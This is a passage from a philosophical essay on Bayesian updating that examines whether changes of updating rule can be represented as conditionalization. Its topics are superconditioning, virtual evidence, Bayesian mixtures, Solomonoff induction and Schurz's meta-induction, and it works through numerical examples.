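Demski qualifies his second claim by conceding that a person who really was "a hard-wired dogmatic probabilist at core" could not become a radical probabilist by a fluid update, except perhaps if we describe the change as self-modification. He thinks his readers can do it because their reasoning is already closer to radical probabilism than to the theory they profess. They only have to start describing themselves correctly and follow the new description.

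This resembles the defence of Field's position on which anyone who abandons an inductive rule shows that it was never her basic rule. Demski's claim would be just as empty if conversion were the only sign that someone had not been a true dogmatist, but he has independent evidence. Before they had heard of Jeffrey, people were already correcting their calibration and doubting theories they had no replacements for. He therefore gives a real answer for most people. They have no fixed updating rule to change, so their conversion is mainly a change of opinion about themselves.

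He says that an agent who follows conditionalization probably doesn't exist, which leaves unanswered the original question of whether such an agent could coherently stop following it.

Some people come close to being an agent with a fixed updating rule. Imagine a forecaster who enters her priors and likelihoods in a spreadsheet every morning and publishes the resulting probability, even when it seems wrong to her. The spreadsheet has no entry for her own reliability. After some years she notices that events given a probability of 80% happen 90% of the time, and she starts to adjust the figures by hand. Her brain never forced her to conditionalize, but her published forecasts always followed the rule until she began adjusting them. It seems, then, that more changed than her description of herself.

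A radical probabilist can say that the forecaster was one all along, because she must have decided to trust the spreadsheet by some means other than the spreadsheet. That may be true of her as a person, but it isn't true of the forecasts. Levi's description fits them better, since she had a commitment, kept to it, and then found a reason to revise it. Nobody could have made a Dutch book against her if she didn't see the revision coming. However, her old rule didn't recommend the revision. Her reason was the spreadsheet's bad record, which counted for her only because she could judge the spreadsheet from outside it. A machine that consisted only of the spreadsheet could not do this, and Demski's concession applies to it in full.

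## Representing a change as conditioning in a larger space

The forecaster's spreadsheet had no entry for its own reliability, so it gave her no basis for the corrections she made by hand. A defender of conditionalization can reply that the spreadsheet was too small. If it had included her credences about how far to trust its figures, she could have entered its track record and reached the same corrections by conditionalizing. The defender can say the same about any change of mind, including a change of updating rule. On this view, an agent who seems to depart from conditionalization is conditionalizing on something our model of her leaves out.

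In 1982, Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out when a single change of credence can be represented as conditioning in a larger space, a method usually called superconditioning. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends their result to cases where the credences could have changed in several ways.

### Adding an event to the model

Suppose someone divides tomorrow's weather into three states: no rain, showers and steady rain. When she goes to bed, her credences in them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When she wakes up, they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Conditionalizing on a proposition about the three states could not have produced this change, because it either reduces her credence in some state to zero or changes nothing.

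To represent the change as conditionalization, we add a new event E and split each state in two, according to whether E happens. Write R for the credences in this larger model. They must agree with her old credences P before she learns E and with her new credences Q afterwards, so for every state s

$$R(s) = P(s) \quad \text{and} \quad R(s \mid E) = Q(s).$$

Diaconis and Zabell proved that such a model exists exactly when there is some constant B such that, for every proposition A,

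$$Q(A) \le B\,P(A).$$

In other words, there must be a limit to the factor by which any credence has grown.

With finitely many states, the proof is short. Suppose first that the model exists. A state is at least as probable as that state together with E, so

$$P(s) = R(s) \ge R(s \text{ and } E) = R(E)\,Q(s).$$

Dividing by R(E) shows that B = 1/R(E) works for every state, and therefore for every proposition, since a proposition's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its states.

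Now suppose that the inequality holds. For each state with positive credence, let

$$R(E \mid s) = \frac{Q(s)}{B\,P(s)}.$$

The inequality ensures that this likelihood is at most 1. The joint probability of s and E is Q(s)/B. Summing over all states gives R(E) = 1/B, and dividing the joint probability by R(E) gives R(s | E) = Q(s), as required.

In the weather example, the credence that grew most was the one in steady rain, which tripled, so we can use B = 3.

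| State | Old credence | Likelihood of E | State and E | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 0.5 | 2/15 | 1/15 | 0.2 |
| Showers | 0.3 | 2/9 | 1/15 | 0.2 |
| Steady rain | 0.2 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1 | | 1/3 | 1 |

The construction assigns E a probability and three likelihoods but doesn't specify what E is, so E could be a forecast she half heard, a dream, or a blow to the head. The numbers are also partly arbitrary. With B = 6, each likelihood is half as large and E has probability 1/6, but the new credences are the same. The change in credences determines only the ratio of the likelihoods, 6 : 10 : 45, and an upper limit of 1/3 on the prior probability of E.

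The choice of B affects what she would have believed if E had not happened. With B = 3, her credences would have been 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so she would have ruled out steady rain. With B = 6, they would have been 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. Her actual change of mind gives us no reason to prefer either value of B.

### Where the representation fails

When there are finitely many states, a change fails the test only if it raises a credence from zero. If P(s) = 0, the larger model also gives zero to s together with E, and dividing zero by R(E) still gives zero. So if a dogmatic probabilist gives credence 0 to the claim that radical probabilism is true, no added event can represent her later conversion. The theorem doesn't apply to a hypothesis she has never thought of, because it compares two sets of credences over the same states, and she has no credence in that hypothesis, not even zero.

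When there are infinitely many states, a change can fail the test without raising any probability from zero, as a change of rule can show. Suppose the woman who drew ninety red balls in a hundred switches from Carnap's method with λ = 1000 to her friend's λ = 2, so that her credence in red on the next draw rises from 0.54 to 0.89. Considered alone, that change in credence is easy to represent as conditioning on an event about seven times as likely if the next ball is red as if it is white.

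But switching methods also changes her credences about longer series of draws. The probability that the next hundred balls are all red is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ by her old method and about 4 × 10⁻⁴ by her friend's. Her credence has grown by a factor of about 10²², so her prior credence in E can't have been more than about 10⁻²². The factor grows without limit as the series gets longer. If she has credences about series of every length, no event to which she gave positive credence could represent the switch.

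So the claim that every change of rule is a conditionalization in some larger model is false as it stands. A defender could say that the agent gave some credence to her friend's method from the start, and so was using a mixture of the two rules. But then her earlier credences about long series of red balls were not the ones that λ = 1000 implies. The defender would be correcting our description of her old credences, whereas superconditioning is supposed to keep those credences as they were and enlarge the model around them.

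### When the change could have gone several ways

The first theorem considers only where the agent ended up. Huttegger asks what happens when she might have ended up with any of several sets of credences, Q₁ to Qₙ. The larger model now needs a partition E₁ to Eₙ such that learning Eᵢ takes her from P to Qᵢ. He proves that such a model exists exactly when her old credences are a weighted average of the possible new ones:

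$$P(s) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where the weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. Each weight is the probability of the corresponding Eᵢ in the larger model.

If the model exists, the equation follows from the law of total probability. To prove the converse, we can make one copy of the set of states for each Qᵢ and give state s in copy i the probability wᵢQᵢ(s). Summing over the copies then gives P(s), and conditioning on copy i gives Qᵢ(s).

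Huttegger calls the equation a generalized reflection principle and traces it to van Fraassen's 1995 paper. Unlike the original principle, it doesn't require the agent to have credences about her own future credences.

The equation is therefore weaker than the martingale property, which the argument about bets on one's own future credence supported. The agent in that argument had credence 0.7 in X and thought it would become 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. Her expected future credence was 0.6, so a bookmaker could exploit her. But 0.7 is 2/3 of 0.9 plus 1/3 of 0.3, so there is a model in which she conditionalizes and the move to 0.9 has probability 2/3, rather than the 1/2 she gives it.

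Her own credences fix the weights if the states settle which new credences she will have and, whichever ones she comes to have, she is then certain that she has them. Under these two conditions, Huttegger derives the ordinary reflection principle from the generalized one. If we enlarge the states in the example to satisfy both conditions, no model is available any longer, including the one with weights 2/3 and 1/3.

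These results constrain an agent who thinks she may switch rules. The agent in the earlier example has a credence of 0.5 in wind and 0.6 in rain given wind. Suppose she may keep conditionalization, which takes her credence in rain to 0.6 on a windy day, or adopt a new rule that takes it to 0.8. On a still day, both rules make her certain that it is still. Her present credences are an average of these outcomes only if the move to 0.8 has a weight of zero, so we can't represent the switch as something she might learn.

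Suppose we add a second new rule, which takes her to 0.4 on a windy day. We can assign a weight of 0.1 to moving to 0.8, 0.1 to moving to 0.4, 0.3 to staying at 0.6, and 0.5 to a still day. Her average credence in wind with rain is then 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.30, which matches her present credence. In the larger model, she learns something on a windy morning that favours one rule or another, and her present credences already allow for each result. If the weights are her own credences about what she will do, she also satisfies Demski's advice not to expect to depart from her conditional credences on average, which follows here from the averaging equation.

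A related problem arises for an agent who expects either to keep her current credences or to move to one specific alternative. Her current credences can't be a weighted average of themselves and different credences unless the different ones have weight zero. Suppose the woman with the urn thinks there is a 10% chance that her friend will persuade her tonight, taking her from 0.54 to 0.89. For this to count as learning, her credence must fall to about 0.50 if he fails, so his failure would have to count as evidence for a white ball. This seems reasonable if she thinks his success depends on the truth about the urn, but odd if she thinks it depends on how much wine they drink.

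### Two sets of possible credences

Huttegger also asks when the same prior could lead to two different sets of possible credences, each through its own partition. The two sets might belong to two people, or to one person at different times. The prior must be a weighted average of the credences in each set separately. If we don't know the prior, a suitable one exists if and only if some credence function is a weighted average of the first set and also of the second.

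For a single proposition, it is easy to check whether a common prior exists. Suppose that a person's credence in rain on Friday will be 0.3 or 0.6 on Monday, and 0.5 or 0.9 on Tuesday. A prior of 0.55 lies between the values in both pairs, so both could come from it by conditionalization. If Tuesday's possible credences were 0.7 and 0.9, no prior would lie between the values in both pairs. Whatever her credence on each day, she would then be willing to sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for $0.65 on Monday and to buy one at that price on Tuesday. Adapting a result of Dov Samet's from game theory, Huttegger shows that, in general, there is no common prior exactly when some gamble is favorable according to every credence function in one set and unfavorable according to every one in the other.

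Suppose someone has seen the ninety red balls and is choosing between λ = 1000 and λ = 2. After the next draw, λ = 1000 will give her a credence of about 0.536 or 0.537 that the following ball is red, depending on the colour drawn, while λ = 2 will give her about 0.88 or 0.89. These ranges don't overlap, so whatever her credence about that ball is today, she can't regard both methods as ways of learning from the next draw.

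The theorem doesn't require the person to reach her Tuesday credences by conditionalizing her Monday ones. In the example with the prior of 0.55, someone who is at 0.3 on Monday will be at 0.5 or 0.9 on Tuesday, and 0.3 is not an average of those. Huttegger connects this with a view that Timothy Williamson introduced and Sarah Moss developed, on which a person's credences at each time should come from an underlying prior and her evidence at that time, so her earlier credences don't directly constrain her later ones. Since people lose evidence as well as gain it, someone could be certain of a proposition on Monday and certain that it is false on Tuesday, if the underlying prior gave both possibilities positive probability.

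This lets the defender represent even a convert who started at credence zero, by tracing both her old and new opinions to an older prior. But he then gives up the usual link between today's credences and tomorrow's. An agent who updates from her Monday credences can't use an underlying prior that she has forgotten or never knew she had.

### Virtual evidence

The likelihoods in the weather example were partly arbitrary, but their ratio was not, so the agent can use the ratio and leave out the event. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this method and called it virtual evidence. The agent assigns likelihood ratios as if she had observed something, although her model contains no event for it. She multiplies her credences by these numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the weather example, multiplying her old credences in the three states by 6, 10 and 45 and rescaling gives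 her new credences.

Jeffrey's rule describes an uncertain observation by the agent's resulting credence, while virtual evidence describes it by how strongly the observation favors one possibility over another. This difference matters when there are two observations.

Suppose Ann and Ben usually go to parties together. You give credence 0.4 to both being at tonight's party, 0.4 to neither, and 0.1 to each being there alone. You glimpse a coat like Ann's, then hear a voice like Ben's. Each impression alone would raise your credence that the person is there from 0.5 to 0.6, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2. The table compares two ways of updating on both impressions. One uses Jeffrey's rule to set your credence that Ann is there to 0.6, and then does the same for Ben. The other applies the two likelihood ratios.

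| Who is there | At first | Jeffrey's rule, coat then voice | Jeffrey's rule, voice then coat | Virtual evidence, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.400 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.563 |
| Ann alone | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Ben alone | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| Neither | 0.400 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.250 |

Under Jeffrey's rule, the person you noticed first ends up with the higher credence, about 0.62 against 0.60. Once you have seen the coat, your credence that Ben is there is already 0.56, because the two people usually come together. Moving from 0.56 to 0.60 takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, so the voice has much less effect than if you had heard it first. Virtual evidence gives both people a credence of about 0.66 in either order, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

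If your considered credence in Ben's presence after hearing the voice is 0.60, Jeffrey's rule still gives the correct values for your other credences, so long as rigidity holds. It would be a mistake, though, to treat 0.60 as a measure of what the voice contributed. According to Demski, Jeffrey regarded this dependence on order as a defect and so recommended the other method.

Virtual evidence is especially useful for combining reports from experts. Demski imagines asking two friends whether humans or aliens made an ancient artefact. A metallurgist considers her test results four times as likely if humans made it, and an anthropologist considers the style twice as likely if aliens did. Multiplying the ratios gives 2 to 1 in favour of humans. If your prior odds were 3 to 1 for humans, they become 6 to 1, and you don't need to know anything about metallurgy. But you have to judge that the reports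 are independent. If the anthropologist formed her opinion after talking to the metallurgist, multiplying the ratios would count some of the evidence twice.

### Can the update itself be an event?

In *Radical Probabilism* (August 2020), Demski denied that a dogmatic probabilist could use virtual evidence. The standard definition of P(H | E) divides one probability by another, so E has to be an event that already has a probability, and virtual evidence doesn't have one.

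A reader objected in the comments that one can simply add the event to the probability space. He used Pearl's example of a neighbour who telephones to say that your burglar alarm has gone off. Pearl treats the call as uncertain evidence about the alarm, but the reader proposed conditionalizing on the call itself. Suppose your credence in a burglary is 0.01, and the alarm goes off with probability 0.95 if there is a burglar and 0.01 if there isn't. If you think your neighbour would call with probability 0.4 if the alarm went off and 0.1 if it didn't, the call has probability 0.385 given a burglary and 0.103 otherwise. Your credence in a burglary then rises to about 0.036. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the call would give the same answer, because only their ratio matters.

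The reader added that the agent doesn't have to accept the strength a messenger claims for her message. If the neighbour says she is 99% sure, but the agent knows she is often wrong when she says so, it can use a lower ratio. The agent works out the ratio from its beliefs about the neighbour, and could have done so before she called.

Demski agreed that one can add an event, even one that consists only of making a particular update, but he thought this left his main claim intact. In ordinary conditionalization, an agent identifies what she has learned, looks up its likelihoods in her existing credences, and calculates her new credences. When the event is added afterwards, she arrives at the new credences first and then chooses likelihoods that lead to them, so the change satisfies Bayes' theorem even though she didn't use the theorem to work out what to believe.

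Demski had in mind an agent that corrects its own calibration while responding to many other influences on its credences. In logical induction, the agent looks for a set of credences at which all these influences balance. There may be more than one such set, and the agent doesn't hold credences about which one it will reach and then learn which it reached. It could conditionalize only on the balanced set itself, which is what it is looking for. He said his argument depended on this case and that examples like the telephone call were only illustrations. The reader then accepted that logical induction is different, but maintained that many of Demski's everyday examples do contain an event to conditionalize on.

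Their final positions are compatible, and both seem right. Whether an everyday change involves calculation or only redescription depends on the agent's earlier credences. Imagine a runner with a credence of 1/4 that she will win a race. Shortly before the start she feels unusually strong, and her credence rises to 3/4. We can represent this as conditionalization on the feeling, provided that she considered the feeling nine times as likely if she was going to win as if she wasn't. An experienced runner may have known roughly how often that feeling came before her victories, and used that knowledge. A beginner may never have thought about it, in which case the ratio of nine comes from the change it is supposed to explain. Diaconis and Zabell themselves thought that assigning prior probabilities to many kinds of sensory experience was forced.

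Huttegger discusses a neater way of supplying the missing event. An agent whose credence rises to 3/4 can conditionalize on the proposition "my new credence is 3/4". He points out that this proposition describes the effect of the experience, not the information that caused it. If she trusts her future credence, conditionalizing on the proposition gives her a credence of 3/4, but she can do this only after she knows that 3/4 is her new credence.

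Demski returned to the relation between evidence and belief in a short essay of February 2025. He compares credences to prices in a betting market. A judge who settles a bet acts like a trader with unlimited money, pushing the price to $1 or $0, while other traders push it only part of the way. He uses "judgement" for anything that can act both as evidence about earlier prices and as a prediction that later prices may overturn. For example, a philosophical intuition counts for or against a theory, but other intuitions may overturn it.

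Demski adds that a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2, which shifts a belief only partway, looks like a finished input from outside, whereas the agent can still criticise a judgement after using it. But Demski gives no general way to decide how far a judgement should shift a belief, so the essay doesn't explain where the likelihoods come from.

### Describing, computing and justifying a change

Calling a change of rule "really" a Bayesian update can mean that some larger model describes the change as conditionalization. By the first theorem, this is true in the finite case of every change that raises no credence from zero, including changes caused by a drug or a concussion. The claim is then correct but almost uninformative. The condition for several possible outcomes is stricter, since it rules out a foreseen switch that could move a credence in only one direction.

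The claim can also be about what produces the change. Skyrms described a machine whose credences shift in ways that its engineer can't explain by conditionalization, although the machine may be conditionalizing at a lower level, in its internal code. Huttegger notes that the machine could work like this only if its visible changes satisfy the averaging condition. Changes that violate the condition would therefore refute the hypothesis about the lower level, but changes that satisfy it wouldn't confirm the hypothesis, since a machine that worked in some other way might satisfy the condition too.

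To compute her new credences, an agent must already have credences about E and about how E bears on everything else; the existence of a model is not enough. One test is whether someone who knew her old credences and was told that E had happened could have worked out the new ones. The experienced runner passes, and so would the forecaster if her spreadsheet had included an entry for its reliability before its record came in. If we add the entry after seeing her corrections, we can make it fit any corrections she might have made.

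Representing a change this way doesn't show that it is justified. Huttegger calls the larger model "a purely formal construct" and gives the example of an agent who may come to have either of two sets of credences. Whichever set she comes to have, she will be 90% sure that she has the other. Any weighted average of the two sets is a prior from which she could reach them by conditionalization in a larger model. But either set would make her badly wrong about which credences she has, so we shouldn't regard the change as an improvement. The weights also needn't match her prior credences about which set she will end up with. If the model gives the first set a weight of 0.8, her prior credence that she will end up with it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

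He therefore treats representability as, at most, a necessary condition for rational learning. He reasons that a change that isn't representable can't come from learning which member of a partition is true. Whether that makes the change irrational depends on whether rational learning always involves a partition. Schoenfield's radio listener, who had credence 0.5 in rain in Singapore, would move to 1 if she heard a report of rain and stay at 0.5 if she heard nothing. To represent her as learning from a partition, we must give the report a weight of zero, although she thought it had a 25% chance. She therefore fails the test even though she conditionalized on what she learned. She would pass if she lowered her credence to one third when she heard nothing, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5.

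Huttegger takes such cases as a reason to doubt that the original situation involves genuine learning. He mentions Bernhard Salow's argument that agents with overlapping evidence can arrange inquiries biased towards conclusions they would like. He also cites the sure losses and lower expected accuracy of agents who conditionalize on such evidence. He doesn't consider these reasons decisive. They are good reasons for the listener to take account of silence, but they have less force against a radical probabilist who changes her mind by thinking, because she may deny that she was finding out which member of a partition was true.

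## Treating rival updating rules as hypotheses

Superconditioning adds an event to an agent's model after she has changed her mind. She could instead give some credence in advance to each prediction method she might want to use. Conditionalization will then shift her credence towards the methods that predict well.

### Two methods and ten tosses

Suppose an agent is about to watch a series of coin tosses and has two prediction methods in mind. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(s + 2) after h heads in s tosses, and is the same as Carnap's method with λ = 2. The other method, alternation, gives each side a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, then 0.9 to whichever side did not come up on the previous toss. She starts with weight 0.99 on Laplace's rule and 0.01 on alternation.

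If a method gives a probability for the next toss after every possible record, she can multiply those probabilities along any sequence to get the method's probability for the whole sequence. She can therefore treat each such method as a hypothesis about the coin, however anyone arrived at it. Even the preacher's rule, which made Peter incoherent when he adopted it, could be one of her hypotheses.

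The first ten tosses alternate, starting with heads. The alternation method gave this sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.194. Laplace's rule gave it 5! × 5!/11!, which is 1/2772, or about 0.00036. By Bayes' theorem, the new weight on alternation is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.194}{0.01 \times 0.194 + 0.99 \times 0.00036} \approx 0.84.$$

She predicts the next toss by averaging the two methods' predictions, using their current weights. After any even number of these tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the alternation method gives it 0.9.

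| Tosses so far | Weight on alternation | Her credence that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.54 |
| 6 | 29% | 0.62 |
| 8 | 60% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 84% | 0.84 |

She has conditionalized at every step, though someone watching only her predictions would say that she had dropped Laplace's rule and adopted another. Further conditionalizing can move her predictions back toward Laplace's rule. If the next two tosses are both tails, the weight she gives to alternation falls to about 17%.

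This is not a change of updating rule, because the weights were part of her credences from the start. A defender of Field's position says the same about every change of rule, but here the claim has content, because she set the weights before the first toss and anyone could have worked out her predictions from them.

A rival rule can come to dominate even if it starts with a very small weight. Suppose the woman with the urn, who used λ = 1000, had given her friend's λ = 2 a weight of one in a billion. Ninety red balls in a hundred draws are about 4 × 10¹³ times as likely under his method as under hers, so conditionalization would have raised that weight to more than 99.99%.

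### What the mixture guarantees

A Bayesian mixture is an average of methods, with weights that change in response to evidence. The best-known guarantee for mixtures uses log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that a method gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, log loss is measured in bits, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of one bit. Probabilities of successive tosses multiply, so their log losses add up to the log loss for the whole sequence.

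Let M be the mixture, and let method i have probabilities Pᵢ and starting weight wᵢ. For any sequence x,

$$M(x) = \sum_j w_j P_j(x) \ge w_i P_i(x),$$

because none of the terms is negative. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

$$-\log M(x) \le -\log P_i(x) + \log \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any member by at most the logarithm of one over that member's weight. This bound holds however long the sequence is, even if no member is true.

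In the coin example, the alternation method had a weight of 0.01, so the mixture's total loss can never exceed that method's by more than log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. After ten tosses, the alternation method has lost 2.4 bits, the mixture 8.8, and Laplace's rule 11.4. If the coin had instead suited Laplace's rule, including the alternation method would have added at most log₂(1/0.99), about 0.015 bits, to her total loss, however many tosses she predicted.

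The agent can include infinitely many methods, as long as she can list them. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) stresses that the bound for each method depends on the method but not on the time. But infinitely many weights that sum to 1 must include arbitrarily small ones, so no single bound in bits covers every method.

A further guarantee holds only if one of the methods, with weight w, gives the true probabilities of the tosses. In that case, the squared gaps between the agent's probability for heads and the true one, summed over all tosses, have an expected total of at most ½ ln(1/w), which is about 2.3 for a weight of 0.01. A finite sum can't contain infinitely many large gaps, so her predictions approach the true probabilities.

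### Every method that a computer could run

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of all computable methods of prediction. In one version, a method that can be written as a program of ℓ bits receives a weight of roughly 2⁻ℓ, so the mixture loses at most about ℓ bits more than that method. An agent who used this mixture would hardly need to worry about omitting a good rule. The mixture already includes Laplace's rule, the alternation method and the forecaster's spreadsheet.

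Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that if the true source of the data is among the methods in a mixture, the mixture's expected total loss is close to that of someone who knows the source, and that no other predictor could have a significantly better bound. His *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* proves that the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) follows Solomonoff in judging predictors by their total squared error.

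No computer can calculate Solomonoff's mixture exactly, even in principle. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, credit Hilary Putnam, among others, with the point that no Bayesian agent can include every possible truth in its prior. If the agent is a program, a second program can run it and always produce the outcome that the agent considers less likely. The agent then never gives the actual outcome a probability above 0.5, so its probability for the first n outcomes is at most 2⁻ⁿ. If it had given some prior weight w to the hypothesis that predicts this sequence with certainty, that probability could never have fallen below w. So w must be zero, which means that every computable agent's mixture leaves out some computable hypothesis.

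### Methods that take turns

A plain mixture compares methods by their whole records, so it can be slow to respond when the world changes. Suppose the coin alternates for 500 tosses and then starts to land at random. By then the alternation method is more than 400 bits ahead of Laplace's rule. That lead shrinks by about 0.74 bits per toss, so the agent will keep expecting alternation for about 570 more tosses.

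She can avoid this by using schedules as her hypotheses, where each schedule names the method to follow on every toss. A schedule's prior weight is the probability of generating it by picking one of the two methods at random and then switching with probability 0.01 before each later toss. A schedule with three switches in 1,000 tosses has a weight of 0.5 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁹⁹⁶. By the same bound as before, she loses at most about 35 bits more than that schedule, even if it is chosen in hindsight as the best one. When the coin stops alternating, she needs only about ten tosses to return to Laplace's rule, because schedules that switch at that moment still hold about 1% of the weight.

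This agent seems to change her method whenever the old one stops working, but she is still conditionalizing, because each switching schedule is an ordinary hypothesis. Her guarantee is useful only if good schedules switch rarely. If they switch on every other toss, the bound is too large to be informative.

### Meta-induction

Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, defends a way of weighting methods that doesn't treat them as hypotheses. He wants to answer David Hume's problem of how to justify induction without assuming that the future will resemble the past. He argues that, in the long run, a person can do at least as well as the best method available to her, whichever that turns out to be. He doesn't try to show that induction is reliable. He calls the strategy meta-induction because it applies induction to the methods' track records.

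On each round, every method in a pool of m methods predicts the next event, with a number from 0 to 1, and scores 1 minus its loss. The loss may be the squared error, or any other function for which the loss of an average of two predictions is no greater than the average of their losses. If method i has a total score of Sᵢ after n rounds, the meta-inductivist gives it a weight proportional to

$$e^{\eta S_i}, \quad \text{where } \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln m}{n+1}},$$

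and predicts the weighted average. Her average score per round then falls short of the best method's by at most

$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

With two methods, the bound is 0.47 after ten rounds, which is a weak guarantee, but it falls to 0.047 after a thousand and 0.015 after ten thousand. It holds for every sequence of events, even if some of the methods are designed to deceive her. She would have no such guarantee if she copied whichever method had done best so far, because each method could start to fail as soon as she copied it.

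Suppose she applies this to the ten alternating tosses, measuring loss by squared error and starting with equal weights on the two methods. The alternation method has the higher score, 9.66 against about 7.01 for Laplace's rule. Here η is 0.71, so the alternation method gets 87% of the weight. A Bayesian with the same starting weights would favour alternation by about 537 to 1.

The two procedures are closely related. If loss is log loss in natural logarithms and η stays at 1, each method's weight is the probability it gave to the data, and multiplying by a prior weight gives conditionalization. Schurz's meta-induction is not conditionalization, because he lets η shrink as the record grows. Each day the meta-inductivist recalculates the weights from the whole record using the new η, whereas a Bayesian would multiply yesterday's weights by today's likelihoods.

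Schurz claims that meta-induction has two advantages over ordinary Bayesian learning. Its pool can include any prior, even one that makes learning from experience impossible, and its weights change during the game. But a Bayesian mixture can also contain such a prior, and its weights change too. The more important difference is which loss the guarantees cover. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and one method always gives heads a probability of 0.99999 while another always gives it 0.5. The first method does better by squared error, with an average penalty of 0.20 against 0.25. But its log loss is over three times as great, because it incurs 16.6 bits each time the coin lands tails. Conditionalization therefore puts nearly all the weight on the second method. An agent who cares about squared error would do better with meta-induction.

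The pool may also include other people, as long as they announce their predictions. A meta-inductivist could follow a radical probabilist who rethinks everything each morning, even without knowing how she reaches her conclusions. New methods may also join, and Schurz cites a theorem showing that long-run optimality still holds if the pool grows less than exponentially with time.

None of this makes any of the methods good, and Schurz acknowledges that the best may be "the best of a bad lot". Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, adds that a track record can't single out one method, because for any method there are others that have agreed with it on every prediction so far and will disagree with it on a later one. A track record can't single out one method in a Bayesian mixture either. A method that follows the alternation rule for ten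 tosses and then expects only heads has the same likelihood after ten tosses as the alternation rule, so only the prior weights can separate the two. Solomonoff's mixture favours the one with the shorter program, but that preference also comes from the prior.

### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

The guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions approach the true probabilities depends on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses to which she gives positive credence.

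Suppose that a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time and that it lands heads 2/3 of the time. She begins with equal credence in each. Every head is twice as likely on the second hypothesis, and every tail twice as likely on the first. After h heads and t tails, her odds in favour of 2/3 are therefore

$$2^{\,h-t} : 1.$$

With a fair coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk, which with probability 1 passes every limit in both directions. Her credence in the 2/3 hypothesis will therefore swing forever between values arbitrarily close to 1 and values arbitrarily close to 0.

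She will be in doubt for little of this time. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, and there is a 94% chance that she is more than 99% sure of one of the two false hypotheses. So she will usually give heads a probability very close to 1/3 or 2/3 on the next toss.

An agent who conditionalizes perfectly can go on changing her mind forever, even though she gives such endless swings a credence of zero. She is certain that one hypothesis is true and that the evidence will eventually settle which. Demski's bookmaker could buy $1 tickets on the 2/3 hypothesis whenever her credence fell below 0.1 and sell them back whenever it rose above 0.9, making at least $0.80 per ticket each time. She is still not open to a Dutch book in the strict sense, because he is not guaranteed a profit in every case that she considers possible.

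The bound on log loss still holds, so she loses at most one bit more than the better of her two hypotheses. But each hypothesis loses about 0.085 bits per toss more than someone who always predicts 0.5, and the total gap grows without limit.

A meta-inductivist with the same two methods does better here because she discounts leads of the size that luck often produces. Suppose 10,000 tosses give 100 more heads than tails. The Bayesian's odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the 2/3 method. The meta-inductivist scores the methods by squared error, and her learning rate η has fallen to 0.024, so she gives the 2/3 method a weight of only about 69% and predicts heads with probability 0.56.

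The Bayesian could have avoided the trouble by giving an initial weight of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. After 120 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, that hypothesis would have had more than half her credence. But she would have had to think of it beforehand, and the coin might have behaved in some other way she hadn't allowed for. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that, on the standard conception of Bayesian learning, an agent can't revise her initial assumptions even when they start to look faulty.

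### "None of my hypotheses"

An obvious safeguard is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that all the others are false, but this hypothesis doesn't determine how probable the data are. The agent could give it a credence of 0.05 and let that rise if the others do badly. To update by Bayes' theorem, she has to multiply 0.05 by the probability of the data given the catch-all. For the fair coin, she would need to know how likely a head is given only that the chance of heads is neither 1/3 nor 2/3.

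She could supply one, for example by spreading her credence evenly over all the other possible biases. The catch-all would then gain credence as the heads and tails balanced out. But it would now be the specific hypothesis that the tosses are independent and the bias is unknown, rather than "none of my hypotheses". That hypothesis is Laplace's rule, and it would predict alternating tosses badly.

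Demski raised this problem after a talk on radical probabilism. A comment on the talk suggests a "Socratic" hypothesis, whose probabilities need not add up to 1. It might assign the same small probability to every reading an instrument could show. If all the ordinary hypotheses assign lower probabilities to the actual readings, the Socratic hypothesis gains weight.

This works as an alarm, but its probabilities are hard to choose. Suppose the Socratic hypothesis gives 0.55 to heads and 0.55 to tails. On a fair coin it beats both false hypotheses, as it should. It also beats the true one, which gives only 0.5 to the result of each toss. Starting from a weight of 1/1000, it would have about 93% of the agent's credence after 100 tosses, even if her only other hypothesis were that the coin is fair. If it gave each side 0.48 instead, it would slowly overtake the two false hypotheses and would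 lose to the true one, but choosing 0.48 requires already knowing roughly how well a good hypothesis should do.

The agent also can't bet on the Socratic hypothesis's predictions. If she includes its probabilities of 0.55 for heads and 0.55 for tails in a mixture, the total exceeds 1, which would open her to a Dutch book. She would have to leave the hypothesis out whenever she made a forecast. So she uses the formula from Bayes' theorem to move credence onto the hypothesis, but she isn't conditionalizing, because she has no probability function to conditionalize.

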